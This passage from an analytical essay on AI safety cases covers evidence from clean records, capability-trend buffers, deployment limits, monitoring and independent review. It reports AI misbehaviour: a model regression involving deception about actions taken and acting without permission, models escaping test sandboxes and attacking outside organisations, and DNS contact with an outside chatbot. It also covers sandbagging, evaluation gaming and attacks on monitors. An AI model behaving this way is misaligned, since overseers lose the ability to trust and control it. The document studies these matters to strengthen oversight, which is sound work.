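Zhao and colleagues found the same reversal, which they call a "too good to be true" case. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the 95% claim in their example. The company then moves it to another city, or installs a new version of its software. How many more clean miles it must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that the change has not made it more dangerous:

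| Confidence that the change made things no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With one percentage point of doubt that the change did no harm, the assessor needs 19 million more miles. With complete confidence, the assessor can add the old miles to the new ones. A developer who adds last year's clean tests to this year's total is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the change certainly did no harm.

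At 80%, the company needs more than twice the mileage that the original car needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor strongly believed the original car was 100 times safer than a human driver, but has only the weaker belief that the changed car is probably no worse than the original. They advise against discarding what is already known and starting again, but think it can be informative to calculate the result both with and without the old record. If the two results differ greatly, the safety case depends on the link between the old car and the new one, and the developer should focus its effort on that link.

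The best evidence linking the old conditions to the new ones is a direct comparison. OpenAI learned something about how GPT-6 Astra compares with its older model by replaying the same coding tasks with both. Further testing of the older model alone could not have shown this. When the setting changes, the developer can run the same model on matched tasks from both settings.

A long record also loses value if its runs weren't independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor who has some doubt that the runs are independent. As clean runs accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, then falls towards zero. A long clean stretch could mean that the system is safe or that conditions stayed easy throughout, and the assessor can't tell which from more runs of the same kind.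 An agent that spends three months on routine bug fixes could build up a record like this.

### What the records leave out

The method assumes the old record is accurate and complete, so errors and gaps in it matter. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record a failure but not its type. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by intervening when the car is safe or by allowing something dangerous. The hypothetical developer's monitor can fail in the same two ways.

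Not knowing the type of error does no harm if the monitor has made no errors, but after a single error it can make an assessor much too confident. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions would restore an assessor's confidence to 95% after one error that followed about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew the type of error needed about 10 trillion more, while one who didn't would have concluded that about 10 billion were enough. With weaker starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions could restore the confidence of the assessor who knew the type.

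A good monitor might make one kind of error and practically never the other, so an error of the second kind is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor made one error, not which kind, can't draw that conclusion and ends up too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious. To correct this, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every type the error could have been and use the lowest result.

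If the monitor halts an agent, even a full log doesn't record what the agent would have done next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the halt was necessary. For cars, researchers try to reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation.

Salako and Muhammad don't model records that are wrong, but by a rough calculation, if scorers notice only 80% of failures, 1,000 runs recorded as clean give about as much evidence as 800 clean runs with perfect scoring. The problem is worse when the quality of the records changes along with the setting. Suppose the invented developer's testers, who read every log, noticed 90% of failures, and its engineers, who mostly check finished work, notice 30%. If the agent then fails twice as often in use, its *recorded* failure rate will still be a third lower than in the tests, which would seem to support the no-worse-than-before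 assumption.

### Presuming that the next model is still below the threshold

Frontier developers seldom use this kind of calculation. When they carry results from one model to the next, they tend to use a rule about timing. Google DeepMind, for example, defines critical capability levels, at which it thinks a model could do severe harm without further safeguards, and sets a lower "alert threshold" for its tests. Barrett and colleagues, citing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, report that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled round of testing will stay below the critical level.

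DeepMind expects its next model to be more capable, and presumes only that it won't be *much* more capable. This premise differs from "no worse than before". The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be wider than the progress made between tests.

Google DeepMind's testing schedule has varied. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported in May 2024 that the company would test again after each sixfold increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning a model. DeepMind's scheming case covered successor models within four months. A later version of the framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds that the company may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

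Trend estimates give a rough check on whether a buffer is wide enough. Suppose a developer decided that a model would be dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's measure of task length. (This limit is invented, though METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.) If the developer's current model has a horizon of two hours, it is three doublings below the limit.

METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 207 days for the trend since 2019 to 89 days for models since 2024. METR made the 89-day estimate in January 2026, before a correction in March lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Recent models also did better on the institute's own cyber tasks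 than expected from the earlier trend.

| Doubling time | Time from 2 hours to 16 hours | Growth in four months | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | about 620 days | 1.5 times | 10.6 hours |
| 4.2 months | about 380 days | 1.9 times | 8.3 hours |
| 89 days | about 267 days | 2.6 times | 6.2 hours |

The last column shows where the alert threshold would have to be if the developer tested every four months and the trend held exactly. A model with a two-hour horizon is comfortably below the threshold at every rate, but a model with an eight-hour horizon is not. Its successor's horizon would reach about 12 hours by the next test at the slowest rate and nearly 21 hours at the fastest. Whether testing every four months under a rule like DeepMind's is safe therefore depends on how close the last model came to the limit and on which trend is right.

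Measurement error requires an even wider buffer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of METR's interval was about three and a half times its standard estimate. To allow for an error of that size as well as four months of growth at the fastest rate, a developer would have to set its alert threshold below two hours, which the invented developer's model would already have crossed.

Trends also describe the average of many models from many companies, and one release can score well above the trend line. Better software around a model can raise its score without any new training, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo's attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. A trigger based on computing power would miss that kind of improvement. The trend also leaves out what the developer knows about what it is trying to build. Barrett and colleagues distrust DeepMind's rule mainly because the company is working to strengthen some of the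 abilities that its safety case relies on the model lacking.

I think the rule is a defensible way to schedule tests if the developer publishes the buffer size and the growth rate it assumed. The rule is much weaker as evidence about a particular new model, which the developer can test if it already exists.

### A successor that got worse

Capabilities have tended to increase from one model to the next, but a model's tendencies may not change in a consistent direction. A developer therefore has less reason to expect a successor to be as well behaved as the previous model than to expect it to be as capable.

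In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of what researchers had found in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, had drawn fewer than half as many serious flags as its predecessor when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks. Someone extrapolating from that result would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be at least as good.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation: it would proceed with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

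Both regressions bear directly on a claim like the invented developer's, which is about unauthorised actions. OpenAI found them by testing the new model. GPT-6 Astra's record could not have revealed them, because nothing the new model did could change that record.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes give no rates, so they don't show how much worse the model was. One regression also doesn't show how often successors get worse. A developer that was 90% confident in each new version should expect to be wrong about one version in ten, so a single failure is compatible with that level of confidence. But it does rule out the complete confidence a developer needs before it can simply add an old model's clean runs to a new one's.

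The case also offers only limited reassurance about re-testing, because the regressions OpenAI caught were ones its tests could detect. If a new model had behaved worse but become better at recognising tests, the same tests might have shown an improvement. Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's guidelines for future training runs includes measures relevant to this problem, including tracking whether models recognise or game evaluations and stress-testing worst-case behaviour.

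A small re-test can also miss the change. Suppose version 1.0 of the invented agent almost never takes a harmful action, and version 1.1 does so in 1% of tasks. If the developer reruns its 40 agent tasks on version 1.1, there is a 67% chance that it will again see no harmful actions, and the results will not distinguish the two versions.

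## Setting limits on the case and withdrawing it

Every safety case relies on some untested assumptions. The hypothetical developer can't reproduce all the five-day tasks its engineers will think of, and rerunning 40 short tasks after each update would often miss a problem. But the developer can limit the harm that a false assumption could cause, watch for evidence that the assumption is false, and decide in advance how to respond.

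### A limit, a warning sign and a response

The developer may be unsure of the assumption that the agent respects restrictions on the fifth day as reliably as in the first two hours. It could then begin by limiting every task to two hours, with software that ends the session when the time is up. Telling the agent to stop after two hours would be a much weaker limit, because it depends on the agent following instructions, which is the behavior in doubt.

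The developer also needs a warning sign that appears before serious harm occurs. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how researchers distinguish lagging from leading indicators of safety for self-driving cars. Lagging indicators, such as accidents, measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses and handovers to a human driver, suggest how safe the car will be. For the agent, a leading indicator could be how often it tries to get round a restriction, including the times when something stops it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count such an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model calls it off.

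The warning sign needs a threshold. Suppose the developer assumes that the agent will try to get round a restriction in no more than one task in 200. If that is right, the chance of seeing three or more such tasks in the first 100 is at most about 1.4%. If the true rate is one in 20, the chance is about 88%. Three in 100 is a reasonable threshold because it would rarely cause a false alarm and would usually detect a rate ten times higher than assumed.

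The developer should choose the response at the same time, because once engineers depend on the agent, they will have reasons to explain a warning away. The table below gives responses for the main untested assumptions in the invented example.

| Untested assumption | Limit on use | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent respects restrictions for five days | Software ends every task after two hours | It tries to get round a restriction in three of the first 100 tasks | Suspend use and test the agent on tasks with more restrictions |
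| Internet access doesn't lead it into unauthorised actions | It can read approved sites only, and has no engineers' login details | It contacts any other site or searches for login details | Cut off internet access for every copy until someone has read the logs |
| Notes kept between sessions don't change its behaviour | Software erases the notes after each task | It stores information somewhere else for later use | Stop the agent, delete the information and re-test |
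| The monitor catches serious problems | A person also reads every log | The reader finds a serious action that the monitor missed | Suspend use until the monitor passes new tests |
| Several copies are no riskier than one | Only one copy works on any body of code | One copy reads or changes another's files | Stop all copies that could have been involved |
| The tests still describe the model in use | Version 1.0 only, with fixed agent software | Anyone changes the model, its tools or its standing instructions | The case lapses until the developer has re-tested the agent |

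With all of these limits, the agent could do little of the work the developer wanted it for. If the developer later gathers evidence for the assumption behind a limit, it can relax that limit. Until then, the developer should rewrite the claim to cover only the limited agent.

Limits can fail too. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The invented developer relied on a sandbox for its 40 agent tasks, so those tests also needed limits, warning signs and someone ready to stop them.

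### Expiry dates, triggers and the power to suspend

An expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as engineers gradually finding new uses for an agent or outsiders finding new ways to attack it. The invented claim covers three months and 2,000 tasks, so the safety case should expire at whichever limit comes first. If engineers used the agent twice as much as expected, they would reach 2,000 tasks in about six weeks, and the calculated risk would not cover the rest of the three months.

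The developer can choose the period by estimating how soon the evidence will go out of date. If a model update is planned in two months, a six-month period is too long. The period also shouldn't be much longer than the developer's experience with similar agents can justify. The agent's permissions should lapse automatically when the period ends, because a busy team could miss the date if the agent keeps running until somebody objects.

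Some events should trigger a review before the expiry date:

- The developer changes the model, its agent software, its tools or its permissions.
- The agent gets a new group of users or a new kind of task.
- Someone publishes an attack, or a way of eliciting more from a model, that the original tests did not include.
- The developer finds a fault in the old tests, such as a scorer that missed harmful actions.

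Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI uses both kinds of rule. Under EU rules, the company commits to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models but only to some internal deployments, so an internal agent like the invented one might fall outside it.

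The wording of a trigger for stronger safeguards determines who bears the burden of proof. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. A rule that required proof of the capability would have let work continue under the old safeguards while researchers looked for more evidence. A rule that applies when the developer can't rule the capability out requires the stronger safeguards without waiting for that evidence.

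Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning. According to DT Next, which cites messages seen by The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the July attack that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees are unnamed, and an OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously. If their account is right, the employees who saw the warning could not stop the tests themselves and depended on executives who were trying to meet a deadline.

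OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar division of authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can therefore influence a release but can't stop it. The invented developer could instead let the person reading the logs, the security team or the safety lead suspend the agent without the others' agreement. An unnecessary suspension would lose a few days of work, but leaving a dangerous agent running could do far more harm. Restarting the agent should require a written explanation and approval from someone who doesn't manage the project.

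Suspending a case stops the agent while people find out what happened. If they find that the monitor raised a false alarm, use can resume. If a linking premise turns out to be false, the developer should withdraw the case or replace it with a narrower one that doesn't need the premise. Stopping an agent in the middle of a five-day task can do damage, for example by leaving a database half-changed, so the developer should practise stopping the agent and restoring its work before the first long task begins.

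### Widening use in stages

The best evidence about new conditions comes from observing the system in them. In a staged deployment, the developer allows a small amount of use, observes it, updates the safety case and then allows more. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model this way, while giving a few staff monitored access to it.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out a circularity in this method in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty makes it hard to justify large-scale use. They propose that developers combine testing with rigorous engineering, feedback from deployment and a good safety culture. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) predicts that phased deployment and similar schemes "won't work the way you hope they will", and objects that testing a car's safety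 on the road without a driver is itself unsafe.

The developer therefore needs a reason to accept the first stage that doesn't depend on evidence from that stage. For the invented agent, the reason could be that its permissions are too narrow for any action to cost $1 million.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast to widen use with a method they call confidence bootstrapping. The method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the assessor's degree of confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. After a period without mishaps, it gives the "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit.

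Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a fleet of self-driving vehicles has no such fault, and the fleet then operates for two months without a mishap. The assessor can now be at least 94% confident that it will operate for another ten months at the same scale without one. In the least favourable case, a faulty fleet would have had about a 69% chance of surviving the first two months but only a 16% chance of surviving the next ten. The two clean months therefore make a fault less likely but don't rule it out. Of the 94%, 90 points come from the assessor's initial confidence and only four from the two months of operation.

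The horizon is also an amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. In the example, a fleet five times as large would reach the ten-month horizon in two months. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, a year without mishaps supports about another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In another of their examples, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years before the manufacturer starts adding ten a month, and the horizon falls to ten months. If the manufacturer adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

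For the invented agent, the method requires high prior confidence. Suppose the developer wants to run 333 tasks and, if all are clean, be 99% confident about the remaining 1,667. The developer would have to start about 98.3% confident that the agent would never take a $1 million unauthorised action. Even then, the developer's confidence about the first 333 tasks could be as low as 98.3%, so those tasks would still need the narrow permissions.

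Bishop and colleagues think confidence in a complete absence of faults is plausible for something very simple, such as a device that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close, but not generally for a car's main driving software. It is even less plausible for a language model. The assessor can instead be confident that the failure rate is too low to matter over the planned period. For 2,000 tasks, a rate of one in two million would add only about 0.1% to the risk. But the invented developer's evidence doesn't justify that confidence about the model. The justification would have to come from access limits that engineers can verify and that stay in place.

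The method is also valid only if neither the system nor its use changes. After a clean run of two-hour tasks, the developer can use it to decide how many more of them to allow, but not whether to allow five-day tasks. Expanding from 10 engineers to 50 increases the scale and may also bring in different kinds of work. Adding internet access changes the kind of use. The developer should therefore make one change at a time and go back to a small group whenever it adds a new tool or longer tasks.

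A single mishap ends the calculation, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early on because an acceptably safe system should almost never fail so soon. A developer that fixes the agent after a harmful action should restart its count, because the fix may not have made the agent safer.

### Harms that appear late or never reach the log

Confidence bootstrapping works only if the developer would have noticed a mishap. Bishop and colleagues observe that assessors may have to count only serious accidents, since those are the ones people report and log. Harm from an AI agent may be much less visible than a car crash. An agent could leave a weakness in a program that an attacker discovers a year later, copy confidential data without anyone noticing, or slightly bias a series of research results.

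Suppose engineers notice only a tenth of the harmful actions in the first two months. The record then provides about as much evidence as six days of perfect observation. In the example above, the assessor's confidence about the next ten months would be about 91% instead of 94%. If every harm took more than two months to appear, the clean record would add nothing and confidence would stay at 90%.

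Staged deployment can make slow harms worse, because each stage that seems free of problems leads to a larger one. If a problem introduced in the first month takes six months to surface, the developer may have given the agent to all 200 engineers by then, and all of them could have the same problem in their code.

The developer can wait at each stage until harms have had time to appear, which is practical if they usually surface within weeks but not if they take years. The developer can also plant harmless weaknesses in the agent's work and count how many the reviewers find. If they find two out of 20, the detection rate is roughly 10%, which is a good reason not to widen use.

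Good logs let analysts find some harms later. In their study of self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, conditions and inputs for each decision, so that analysts can judge afterwards whether the decision was correct. They also want analysts to make that judgement independently of the monitor's score. If the invented developer counted a task as clean whenever its monitor raised no alert, it would be relying on the monitor's output to check the monitor.

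### Safety cases that developers update during use

Updating a large safety case by hand is slow, so a developer may be tempted to leave it unchanged after release. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that partly automates the work. The software links claims in the case to measurements of the system, so that when a measurement changes, people can see which claims they need to review. The paper demonstrates the idea on the cyber template, using methods from the self-driving car industry. Guidance in that industry, UL 4600, already has developers update a safety case with feedback from actual operation.

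For the invented agent, the software could link the claim that the agent respects restrictions to the number of times the agent tries to get round them. After a third attempt within 100 tasks, the software would flag the claim and everything that depends on it, including the conclusion. The software can't flag an assumption that nobody wrote down or detect a harm that nobody measures.

When a safety case is easy to update, the writer could respond to each bad result by adding a reason why it doesn't matter and leaving the conclusion unchanged. The developer can prevent this by setting the thresholds for withdrawing the case before use begins, and by keeping old versions so that a reviewer can see what changed.

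Company safety policies already include part of this idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate, and typically call for evaluations before, during and after deployment. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has been trying to use safety cases for training as well, while the model is still changing.

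### OpenAI's attempt to apply this to training

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

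The August post also set out a response to warnings. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all training and other work with tools, so the company extended it. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rightly requires proof for continuing the activity rather than for pausing it, but a model could keep working for about an hour, roughly as long as OpenAI's long-running model had needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

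At the end of September, OpenAI proposed broader guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include an alert that contacts a person on call and can automatically pause a run. OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof records of what agents did, and thresholds that block a run if the model recognises tests too often. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

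According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines call for written dissents, the ability to undo changes, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three must approve a run, any one of these people can veto it. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that senior managers aren't the only people who can stop a run. He doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

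Some of this is now reportedly in force. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs a model must get Control Room's permission before each answer. Any agentic task must have an approved safety case, and a monitoring model can order a stop by itself. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models can't run until it recovers. An expiry date should work the same way, so that use ends unless someone has actively approved it.

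The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitor decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem. The monitor detected one in September, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. When it resumed on 1 October, it had replaced the limit that didn't work with a stricter one, disconnecting the models from the internet.

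On 18 November, OpenAI described three stages for its models, which start in sandboxed research, then go to employees for practical work, and finally to outside users. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. As the model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each review therefore needs a linking premise that connects behaviour under tight restrictions to behaviour under looser ones. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't specify how often it does.

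OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without triggering a review, unless other evaluations caught the change. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the rules.

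Almost everything known about these controls comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't verify its published perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Its descriptions of approved safety cases don't show how strong the arguments are, and an approval could rest on a detailed case or a short form.

Outside checks have begun, however. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have behaved this way in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz welcomes this but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise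 to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

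## Reviewing a safety case written by someone else

Apollo's evaluators have less reason than OpenAI's staff to want OpenAI's arguments to succeed. This matters because, as other industries have learned, people who write a safety case tend to overrate it.

### Why authors overrate their own cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork.

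That record was less relevant than it looked. The RAF had added mid-air refuelling in the 1980s, so the earlier years of safe flying were without the equipment involved in the accident.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this kind of mistake through confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

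Defenders of safety cases answer that the Nimrod shows what happens when people write them badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but call them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Safety engineers already used the term "paper safety" for a case that only rubber-stamps a decision, and they regard it as a misuse of the method. Assurance 2.0, the framework used in the review of DeepMind's scheming case, changes the method by having authors search for defeaters and resolve them before they call the case complete.

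Searching for defeaters helps only if the author takes them seriously. DeepMind's safety case lists several strong objections to its own argument, including sandbagging and weak oversight of AI agents, then concludes that the argument will hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues point out that it neither estimates the remaining risks nor explains why they are acceptable.

### A procedure for reviewers

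Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and reviewed DeepMind's case with the aim of showing that the system was not safe to deploy. Another reviewer could turn their account into a procedure:

1. *Form an independent view of the hazards.* Work out how the system could cause harm before studying the developer's own analysis.
2. *Check the logic.* See whether the conclusion would follow if every supporting claim were true.
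3. *List the defeaters.* Go through each claim and inference in turn, and note what would answer each doubt.
4. *Weigh the evidence.* Ask how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
5. *Write the strongest counter-case.* Build a separate argument that the case does not justify its conclusion.

Reviewers consider hazards first because a reviewer who starts from the developer's list tends to check that list instead of looking for what it omits. The developer in the invented example compared its tests with the intended use one condition at a time, and noted that the agent would have engineers' login details. A reviewer who began with the harm would ask how anyone could lose $1 million within five days, and might then find that those logins let the agent rent computing power without a spending limit.

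Barrett's team worked out four routes to severe harm in detail. They also considered indirect routes, in which staff rely too heavily on one model and let safety checks decay, and a later model exploits the weakness. They decided how rigorous the case needed to be by considering how severe the harm could be, how much exposure to it there would be, and whether anyone could control it. They had already read DeepMind's paper, so their view of the hazards was not fully independent. They could not compare their hazard analysis with DeepMind's, because DeepMind had not published one.

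Two members each took one branch of the argument to check its logic, then criticised each other's work. One defeater they found was that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to loosen its oversight. It could also do harm openly if the people around it agreed with its actions.

The team recommends grading the evidence only if time permits, because the grades themselves "were not directly useful". They didn't estimate their overall confidence in the case, because such an estimate means little while known defeaters remain unanswered.

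For the initial reading, each member read the paper alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, their notes contained a surprising number of the problems that the structured review later developed. At the end, the team went back to the notes and found a few significant points it had dropped. One was that DeepMind called its case an inability argument, although the case relied on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument. A reviewer with little time should therefore keep the independent readings and drop the grading. But the members with the most experience of AI and safety assurance spotted the most at this stage, so a less experienced team might get less from it.

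The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing hazard analysis and system description before continuing. Instead, they spent some of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had.

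The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had informed a deployment decision. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but later, in its safety framework, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers thought of 14 possible purposes for the case, from supporting a deployment to heading off regulation, and chose to judge it by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, many of their objections are better read as what a deployment case would have to add.

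### Three counter-cases against DeepMind

In their counter-cases, the reviewers argue only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion that Gemini can't cause severe harm, without trying to show that it will.

In one counter-case, the reviewers object that the evaluations are too narrow and that tests for stealth will stop working once a model becomes stealthy enough. DeepMind gave no reason to think this had not already happened. A model used inside the company might also be able to tamper with the software that tests it.

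The reviewers think any one of their objections to the evaluations, if strong enough, could defeat the inability argument. Strength matters because otherwise the mere possibility of sandbagging would defeat every inability argument, even one about a model too weak to write a working program. A developer can reduce doubt about sandbagging by showing that its methods bring out abilities that a model is hiding. DeepMind offered no such evidence, so that objection still applies.

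Another counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut it down. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake at once. If the model also helps write the monitors and logging systems that will oversee it, it could attack them.

In support, the reviewers add the Société Générale case to the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. He acted deliberately, so the case is closer to sabotage than the two accidents are. But he had to hide what he was doing, so the case is better evidence that ordinary oversight can fail than that stealth is unnecessary.

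### Evidence about the product and about the organisation

The remaining counter-case is that testing a model can never justify deploying it if the testing is the only evidence. Tests provide evidence about the product. Safety engineers also expect evidence about the process, meaning how the organisation builds, tests and manages the system. Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which a case without process evidence can fail:

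- The developer doesn't control changes, so the model in use is no longer the one it tested.
- The testing software is faulty, or the model has interfered with it.
- Managers weaken the oversight under commercial pressure.
- The people responsible for safety lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both kinds of evidence. Some AI researchers give process evidence a smaller role. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues imply in their work on AI safety cases that arguments from organisational and training culture are relevant only to systems with low capabilities. The reason may be that careful staff can still produce a capable model that behaves in ways they didn't foresee. Feakins and colleagues disagree, and think a more capable system is more likely to need a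 safe organisation around it.

These positions are compatible if the two kinds of evidence support different claims. Process evidence can show that the developer tested the right version, kept complete logs and will act on a warning, but it can't show what the agent does on the fifth day of a task. Test results can't show that either if they come from the wrong version, so a safety case needs both kinds of evidence.

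Process evidence may also show only that the paperwork was done. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on BAE's safety case, supported it without properly checking BAE's work. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that a process has worked, such as the record of a run that someone stopped. Barrett and colleagues similarly ask developers for examples of failures and near misses, and for proof that they applied the controls they describe.

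Their criticism of DeepMind's competence is less convincing. They suggest that proper competence checks would have caught weaknesses such as a comparison with human performance that "should be taken with a pinch of salt". But DeepMind's own authors wrote that warning, so they had evidently noticed the problem. The case lacked a rule for what to do about a result that its authors didn't trust.

### The critique from York

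Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, a centre for safety engineering. In their March 2026 paper, they go beyond the lack of process evidence and question why AI developers should use safety cases in their present form. Advocates often point out that other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques. Otherwise, we can learn little from nuclear power about whether safety cases will work for AI.

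This argument is sound, and even in those industries the evidence that safety cases work is thin.

They also object to details. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, they found, attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. They oppose writing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), because decisions at one stage affect the others. And they criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that regulators consider a risk case alongside each safety case, since the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case. That objection is about the history of the idea, but the counter-cases against DeepMind do a similar job to a risk case, and writing them helped the reviewers find problems.

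Their alternative starts with hazards and continues throughout the system's life. The developer identifies each hazard and eliminates it if possible. If not, the developer makes the harm less likely or less severe, and records what it did in a hazard log. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case explains these decisions and the evidence for them.

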